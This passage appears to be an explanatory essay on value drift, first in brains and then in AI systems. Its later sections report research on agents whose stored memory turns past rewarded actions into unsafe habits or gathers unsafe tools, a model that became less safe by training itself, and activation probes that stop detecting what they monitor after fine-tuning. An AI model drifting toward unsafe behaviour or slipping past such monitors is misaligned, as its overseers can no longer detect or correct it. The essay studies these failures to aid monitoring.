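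Micou and O'Leary simulated neurons that each prefer a certain direction, and a decoder that tracks these preferences as they change, using only the correlations between neurons and its own estimates from the day before. It needs those estimates because correlations show how far apart two preferences are, but not where they point. For example, three neurons that prefer 0, 90 and 180 degrees produce the same correlations as three that prefer 40, 130 and 220. The decoder stayed accurate long after a fixed decoder had failed, but its errors could build up and eventually degrade it. It is also unclear from neural activity alone whether the code or the world has changed.

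Thirst, pain and sweet tastes motivate animals to some extent without any learning, so the body could provide a reference for continually correcting what an animal has learned to seek and avoid. However, these signals can change too. *On the origin of the reward function* points out that people probably differ in how much they value innate rewards and that experience alters this, most obviously when repeated use changes the value of an addictive drug. According to *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis*, experience can also shift how much social contact an animal or person seeks.

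Even a neuron's target firing rate can change. In *Mitochondrial Regulation of the Hippocampal Firing Rate Set Point and Seizure Susceptibility*, researchers gave networks of cultured neurons a drug that blocks an enzyme in mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. The networks settled at a lower firing rate. When the researchers then used other drugs to reduce or increase activity, the networks still corrected for the change, but they returned within about two days to the new rate instead of the original one.

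Bodily signals also leave many values unspecified. They might maintain a preference for water, but it is harder to see how they could maintain a disposition to refuse a reward for the sake of fairness.

Another reply is that groups of neurons can correct each other when one drifts, so no single group has to stay fixed. Larger populations help because the number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of neurons. Ten neurons form 45 pairs, while 100 form 4,950. In Micou and O'Leary's simulations, larger populations stayed readable for longer. But mutual correction can't detect a change that all the groups share. Clocks adjusted only to match one another can agree and all be slow. In the same way, a person's standards for honesty, fairness and loyalty could loosen together while still seeming consistent.

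The reference could also lie outside the brain, in environmental regularities that animals keep relearning, according to Eppler and colleagues. This works well for a sense of place because features such as walls don't move, but the brain still needs a way to use the information. *Continuous Bump Attractor Networks Require Explicit Error Coding for Gain Recalibration* (2024) analyzes a model of neurons that track position from the animal's own movement. In the model, seeing a landmark is enough to correct the current estimate of position, but correcting the rate at which the network converts movement into position also requires some neurons to signal the size of the error.

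Values have fewer external checks than spatial perception does. An animal that misjudges the position of a wall bumps into it, but a person whose preferences have shifted gets no comparable signal. Other people may partly make up for this through praise, blame and reminders, and written rules and promises can preserve an earlier standard. But other people's values can also change, and might do so across a whole community at once, and a reader's interpretation of a written rule may have changed since it was written.

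The objection does show that correcting a function requires a reference more stable than the function itself, for as long as the correction has to last. The reference need not be a set of synapses, and different references could serve at different times. For places and movements, the world and the body are good candidates. The candidates for moral values are weaker, which makes the case for some lasting internal core stronger, though no experiment has tested for one.

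### Values that people seldom exercise

Any process that corrects a value has to reactivate it, and can fail if it does so too rarely, as in the self-healing simulations. Micou and O'Leary note that artificial networks can also forget items they have not seen for a long time.

A value that is rarely acted on could therefore change without even the person who holds it noticing. Someone who has never been offered a bribe may sincerely say that they would refuse one. Saying so gives them practice at making the claim, but perhaps not at refusing. If their disposition to refuse has weakened, the first sign may be that they accept a bribe.

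How serious this danger is depends on which view is right. A value stored in fixed synapses would survive disuse, and the monkeys' lasting preference for certain images shows that some learned values persist for at least a month without reward. A value that needs maintenance might also be practiced indirectly. For example, returning extra change in a shop could help maintain a person's disposition to refuse bribes, but only if both depend on the same circuits.

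### AI systems that keep being trained

In an artificial network, researchers can check directly whether behavior changes when the weights do. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances that language models took on contested topics during the later stages of training. Further training on examples of preferred and less preferred answers changed the weights but had little effect on the models' stances in the main tests. Stable behavior therefore does not require fixed weights, as the experiments with replay and the code model also showed.

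Training on ordinary conversations, by contrast, shifted stances early and sometimes strongly. In one Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, the probability of a neutral stance changed by 0.38. This training was meant to make the models better at following instructions, not to give them particular values. Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning showed no decline, so a developer relying on them would have missed the change. Tests of conduct can also miss such changes, because they cover only the situations that someone thought to try.

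Frozen weights also don't guarantee constant behavior if the system around them changes. Many AI agents keep a memory of past tasks and consult it before acting. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how this can go wrong even without an attack. An agent stores actions that earned good feedback, retrieves them for tasks that seem similar, and gradually turns a solution that worked under particular conditions into a general habit. An agent can also accumulate unsafe tools it has written or found online.

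*MemEvoBench* (2026) tested the effect of memory by giving models a store of records built to resemble the result of such a history. When the researchers removed the memory and asked the same questions, unsafe behavior fell substantially. Whether this counts as a change of values depends on whether the memory is part of the agent. If it is, the agent's disposition has changed, but if the memory is part of the situation, the model has the same disposition and is responding to different input. For anyone who has to rely on the agent, it is more useful to count the memory as part of it.

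Developers also try to monitor models with probes, which are simple readouts trained on a model's internal activity to detect something, such as a harmful request. If the model's internal representations drift, a fixed probe can fail for the same reason as a fixed readout in the brain. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two fairly small language models and tested them after various updates. Duan measured the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

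Probe performance dropped sharply in about 2 percent of cases when the weights were stored with less numerical precision, and in 43 to 54 percent of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the method. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Probes for refusal mostly kept working, even though some of the fine-tuning targeted refusal, so changing a behavior does not always spoil the probe that monitors it.

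New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still there in a different form. Duan tested realigning the new activity with the old, without any labeled examples, in 111 cases that needed repair, and it worked in all of them. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reduced the problem in advance by using probes that represent each input by its similarity to a set of anchor examples. In a 3-billion-parameter model, these probes lost on average less than 5 points of accuracy after each update tested. They rely on preserved geometry, so they should fail if an update changes how the examples relate to one another.

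Unlike a brain's synapses, an artificial network's weights do not change when nobody is training it, so a seldom-used disposition does not fade with time alone. It can be lost in the next round of training, however, because nothing in an ordinary network restores an old function unless the training does. Such repair can be incomplete. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a model that had become less safe by training itself. Fine-tuning on 1,000 pairs of safety examples raised its rate of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its rate before the self-training.

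Developers can, however, copy a network's weights and restore them exactly, which nobody can do with a brain. Because the saved copy does not drift, developers can compare a later model with it on any question they choose, including questions about situations that rarely arise in use. They can also train the later model to stay close to the copy's answers, as Elcock and colleagues did. The comparison can show that a model has changed, but not whether the change was for the better. Restoring the copy also discards whatever the model has learned since, and it leaves an agent's accumulated memory and tools in place unless developers reset those too.
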